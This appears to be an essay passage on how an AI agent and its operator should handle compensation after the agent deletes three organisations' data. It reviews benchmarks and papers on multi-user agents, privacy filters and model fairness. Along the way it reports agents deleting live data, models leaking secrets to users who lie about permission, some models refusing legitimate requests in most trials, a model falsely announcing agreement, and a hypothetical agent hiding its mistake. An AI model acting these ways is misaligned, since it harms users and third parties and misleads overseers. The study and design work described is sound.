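A model may fail to follow weights and rules even when they are fixed. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, though not the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, on three office tasks. In the first, people of different rank gave the model conflicting instructions, such as a chief executive ordering a halt to a project that an engineer asked to continue. In the second, the model had to guard confidential information, such as salaries, from people who pretended to have permission. In the third, it had to arrange a meeting among people who revealed their availability gradually. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

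| Model | Chose the right instructions | Carried them out | Kept information private | Helped authorized users | Arranged the meeting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
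| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of the 26 models and Llama 3 8B had the lowest. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a perfect privacy score, partly because it also withheld a lot of information from people entitled to it.

Two of the weaknesses matter especially after an accident. Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed, and injured parties competing for a fund will disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62. Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on, and injured parties are likely to keep asking questions for days. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 on privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth.

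In the meeting task, as in collecting claims, the model has to notice who hasn't answered and ask them. The best model failed a fifth of the time, and Llama 3 70B sometimes announced an agreement after a participant had explicitly said no. An agent that declared its list of claims complete in the same way would leave out someone it had harmed.

These tests used only simulated people, whose conflicts were about instructions and secrets, not money owed for harm. The scores measure whether a model can keep several people's affairs separate, which it would need to do after an accident, but not whether it would divide a compensation fund well.

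*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies an agent that represents one person while talking to another whose interests conflict, such as a car seller's agent talking to a buyer. The agent could fail by revealing the seller's lowest price, giving in to pressure, or refusing the seller's reasonable requests. Some cases tested whether an agent working for a mediator or a human resources department would keep third parties' names private.

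Of the 13 models tested, nine did harm in at most 19.5% of trials, as judged by other language models. Three did harm in 53.6% to 75.3% of trials, almost entirely by refusing too much. They ignored a legitimate request in 67% of trials and leaked information in only 3%, while the nine better models ignored a request in 14% and leaked information in 12%. Li and Shi tried a more detailed prompt and extra training, but neither fixed both problems, because reducing leaks tended to increase refusals. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers, so Li has a commercial interest in this problem.

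A leak could expose the clinic's patients, and a refusal could keep the clinic from finding out which of its own records were gone.

### Enforcing the rules outside the model

An operator can take some of these decisions away from the model. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. An ordinary program looks up which protected items each user may see.
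2. It prepares separate instructions for each user, based on their authority and requests.
3. Separate runs of the model write the replies, each with only one user's private information.
4. Another program searches every reply for protected items and replaces the reply with a refusal if that user may not see them.

The system leaked nothing with four models in the privacy task designed by Yang and colleagues, even when users lied about their authority. It also became more helpful, answering 99% of authorized requests with a DeepSeek model (up from about 60%) and 59% with a GPT model (up from 26%).

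The perfect privacy score is weak evidence that the method keeps secrets, because the last program blocks any reply that contains an item from a list of protected words and numbers, and the scoring counts only such replies as leaks. Before that program ran, the DeepSeek model still leaked in 6.8% of cases. The method also needs someone to list the protected items beforehand, and it cannot stop a person from working out a secret from harmless-looking facts, which is easy when three people share a fund.

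Even so, keeping each party's information in a separate run is a sensible precaution. The run that helps the clinic write its claim has no access to the freelancer's contracts, so it can't reveal them under pressure. Separate runs don't remove the conflict of interest, because the same operator controls all of them. Fan and colleagues also give more weight to users with more authority, and an operator would have to replace those weights before using the system to handle compensation.

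### What language models consider fair

If an agent had discretion over the awards, its idea of fairness would matter. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten problems that earlier researchers had given to people. In each problem, the model had to choose the fairest way to share several objects, and sometimes money, among a few people who valued them differently. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

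In one example from the study, two people value three objects as follows:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Giving object 3 to A and object 1 to B makes them equally well off, at 35 each, but leaves object 2 unassigned. Giving A objects 1 and 3 and B object 2 produces the largest total, 120, but A gets 80 and B gets 40. Across the ten problems, people often chose the outcome that left everyone equally satisfied. The models rarely chose it unless it also meant that nobody preferred someone else's share. Only GPT-4o used money to even out the outcomes.

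This result changed when the researchers asked the models to choose from a menu of possible divisions instead of devising one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then consistently picked the equal division, so the models' earlier answers may partly reflect trouble finding one, not just a different view of fairness. The models also mostly maximized the total when nobody told them to be fair. Their answers changed when the researchers made them one of the people sharing the objects, while people's answers did not change significantly. This is a reason for caution when an agent's operator has a stake in the outcome.

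These models are old, but newer ones also differ from people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people, most of them in the United States and Canada. Each participant received some of the ten objects in an imaginary treasure and decided whether to keep that share or swap it for someone else's. The models matched individual people's answers 55% (DeepSeek-R1) to 67% (Phi-4) of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, though no model could match everyone, because people also disagree with each other.

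The models were usually stricter than people. In one comparison, where participants could see everyone's share, people accepted 86% of a set of middling shares and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 19%. Larger models agreed with people no more than smaller ones did. Han and colleagues point out that a model that holds out for a better share can block a deal that the people it represents would have accepted. In the three-party example, an agent negotiating for the clinic might reject $12,000 that the clinic would have been glad to take.

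Models also approved fewer shares when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable". They tended to judge a share against a standard when asked whether it was acceptable, but to consider their own gain when asked whether to swap. Han and colleagues attribute this second difference to the decision itself rather than the phrasing, and recommend that a model report which standard it applied. An operator might therefore be able to influence the answer by choosing the question.

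Neither study tested compensation for harm. No participant had a claim for a loss, and Han and colleagues deliberately left out need and merit. The results are a reason not to assume that a model's judgment matches what the injured parties would accept, but they don't show how a model would divide compensation after an accident. An agent that applies a published rule only has to do arithmetic. Its sense of fairness would matter in harder decisions, such as whether the freelancer's eviction justifies spending a reserve.

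### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes some guidance relevant to these situations. OpenAI organized the October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values, including minimizing harm, honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. That description doesn't limit care to users, so it would cover the retailer.

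Under the Spec, the model should make errors and risks visible and should not evade correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An agent that hid the deletion from its operator would violate this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a separate passage, under which the model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The PocketOS agent was working in a test copy when it deleted the live data.

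The new version also weakened one protection, at least on paper. Mowshowitz notes that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects used to be at the highest level of the Spec, but users can now override it. The clinic could in theory tell the agent to disregard side effects on the retailer, although the rules against serious harm would still apply. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference.

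When instructions conflict, OpenAI's chain of command puts the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October update, says the company wants models to follow this order even when some people disagree with the result. The order can settle a dispute between a developer and a user, but not one between the freelancer and the clinic, who are both users. The retailer cannot give instructions under this order.

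Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude models to be honest about their mistakes and not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people they work for. It also allows different users to have authority over different matters, as in a human organization. That helps when one person manages a budget and another a design, but nobody has given the clinic or the freelancer authority over the fund.

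Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so an operator should build the important duties into its own software and procedures rather than rely only on the model's training.

### What to leave to the agent

The agent could handle the tasks where delay would make things worse. It would stop the harm, preserve the records, tell everyone affected, estimate their losses and start any urgent or shared repairs. The operator or a neutral person would then settle any disputed shares of the compensation under a rule published before the accident.

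Speed is the best argument for using the agent early on. It already has access to the systems, can read the whole log in minutes and can contact a thousand people as quickly as one. People can also check this work afterwards. If the agent tells the clinic that it deleted 400 appointments, the clinic can compare that with a backup or its own calendar. A disputed award is harder to check because there may be no correct figure, and the agent and its operator are both involved in the case.

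It is risky to give emergency work to an agent that has just deleted three companies' data. The agent may have misunderstood the system, and a hasty repair could overwrite recoverable files. The operator can reduce this risk by revoking the agent's permission to delete or overwrite anything as soon as an accident occurs. The agent could then read, copy and send notices, but it would need a person's approval for any irreversible repair. If possible, a second agent with its own credentials should do this work, though it may share the first one's weaknesses if it runs on the same model.

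A harder objection is that estimating losses already decides much of the division. If the agent missed the clinic's canceled appointments, for example, the clinic would lose about half of its award, even if a neutral person applied the rule. The agent's figures should therefore be provisional, and each injured party should be able to correct the figures for its own losses. A person who receives a complete table of awards from the agent may also be tempted to sign it without checking, so it would be better for them to examine the disputed evidence before seeing the agent's estimate.

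An operator that wants similar cases treated alike can write down a rule and have an ordinary program apply it. Some people might prefer to let the agent decide everything for the same reason, and the responses that Han and colleagues collected give this some support, since the models behaved more uniformly than people did. But the injured parties can read a written rule, which they cannot do with a model's judgment.

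The operator has a stake in the result, so it should decide disputed shares only if all the injured parties agree to that. Otherwise the rule should name someone independent to decide them. The retailer should remain free to refuse the award and sue, because it had no part in writing the rule.

### The three-party example, from deletion to payment

Suppose the operator has published a rule of proportional division that names an accountant as the neutral person. At 9:00 the agent deletes the storage. Its software detects the loss, stops the agent's other tasks on that server and cancels its permission to delete. The software also suspends the nightly cleanup, which might erase recoverable data, and sends a copy of the log to an outside company.

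By 9:20 the agent has sent three separate notices. It tells the clinic when the deletion happened, which types of records it affected, what the agent doesn't know yet, and how to reach a person. It also suggests using paper records for the day and asks whether any patient's treatment depends on a missing file. The freelancer gets a similar notice about invoices. The retailer is harder to reach because it has no account, so the operator needs to have kept a contact for every organization whose data the agent can access, including non-customers.

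The notices should state only facts. Liability insurance policies often forbid the policyholder from admitting liability without the insurer's consent, so an agent that promised full compensation could endanger the insurance money everyone is counting on. The insurer has no good reason to object to a plain statement that the agent deleted the files.

The agent then looks for a backup that would restore all three systems. If it finds one, it restores a copy to new storage, leaving the damaged storage untouched, and a technician checks the copy before anyone uses it. If the agent finds no such backup, the technician repairs the systems one at a time, starting with any that affect patients' safety.

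Over the next day the agent fills in each claim from the log, and the operator pays 40% of the logged losses: $3,200 to the freelancer, $4,800 to the clinic and $21,600 to the retailer. The freelancer then adds $2,000 to its claim and the retailer adds $6,000, both with invoices that nobody disputes. The clinic, which has $12,000 of losses in the log, claims another $18,000 for canceled appointments. The freelancer objects, because some of those patients probably came back the following week.

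The accountant decides that question. If the clinic proves the whole $18,000, everyone ends up with 40 cents on the dollar. If the accountant accepts only $10,000 of it, the total of all claims falls to $92,000 and each pays about 43 cents on the dollar:

| | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claim | $10,000 | $22,000 | $60,000 |
| Final award | $4,348 | $9,565 | $26,087 |
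| Already paid | $3,200 | $4,800 | $21,600 |
| Still to pay | $1,148 | $4,765 | $4,487 |

The freelancer and the retailer both gain if the clinic's claim is reduced. If the freelancer had asked the agent to help dispute it, the agent could have explained how to file an objection, but it should not have searched the clinic's appointment book for evidence.

### What the clinic may learn about the retailer's loss

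The clinic has good reason to ask how much the retailer lost, since an exaggerated claim would reduce the clinic's award, but the retailer's reason for keeping its sales records from other businesses is equally good.

Hiding the number itself is hardly possible in such a small group. Suppose the clinic knows only the size of the fund, its own claim of $30,000 and its own award of $12,000. Since every claimant gets the same percentage, it can calculate the total of all the claims:

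$40,000 × $30,000 / $12,000 = $100,000

The other two parties therefore lost $70,000 between them. If the freelancer mentions losing $10,000, the clinic can work out that the retailer lost $60,000. A program that searched the agent's messages for "$60,000" would not catch this. Constrained equal awards would reveal less, because the clinic could infer from a $15,000 award only that each of the others had lost at least $10,000. But privacy alone is a weak reason to choose a different division.

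A better policy is to share what each claimant asks for and receives, but keep the evidence confidential. The claim form should tell the retailer that the other claimants will see both amounts. If one lawyer settles for all three together, the lawyer's ethical rules would require at least that much disclosure. The retailer's order records would go only to the accountant, who would tell the clinic whether they support the $60,000. If the clinic still disagreed, it could hire its own accountant to inspect the records under a promise of confidentiality.

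The same policy protects the clinic's patients. The accountant can count canceled appointments by date and price without seeing anyone's name. Until the retailer has filed a claim and accepted these terms, the agent should tell the other two only that a third organization was affected.

### Speed, cost and small losses

In the example, only about a quarter of the fund has to wait for the accountant's decision, which limits the delay for people who need money today and may object to waiting. If nobody disputes any figures, a program can calculate and pay the final awards without a human decision. The operator can also set a deadline for disputes, such as two weeks, and pay on the existing figures if nobody objects by then.

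Cost is a more serious problem. Six hours of the accountant's time at $300 an hour costs $1,800. The operator should pay this separately if it can. If it comes out of the fund, the clinic's share is $540. That may be reasonable when $18,000 of the clinic's claim is in dispute, because the decision could change its award by up to about $6,150. But if only $1,000 were in dispute, the award would change by less than $300, and the review would cost far more than it was worth. The published rule could settle disputes below a certain size automatically, for example by accepting the claimant's figure with a signed statement.

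When losses are very small, reviewing each claim individually isn't worth the cost. Suppose an agent's mistake costs 1,000 users $5 each, and the compensation fund holds $2,000. Reviewing every claim at $20 each would cost $20,000, ten times the fund. The agent can instead credit $2 to each account and explain how to object. If 1% of users objected, reviewing their claims would cost $200.

Few people will object over $2, so the operator cannot take a lack of complaints as proof that the payments are right. If the agent consistently missed losses among users without a recent login, for example, their money would go to everyone else and probably nobody would complain. A person should check a random sample of accounts, including some that the agent recorded as having no loss. Checking 50 accounts at $20 each would cost $1,000, half of this fund, so the operator should pay for it as a cost of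 running the agent.
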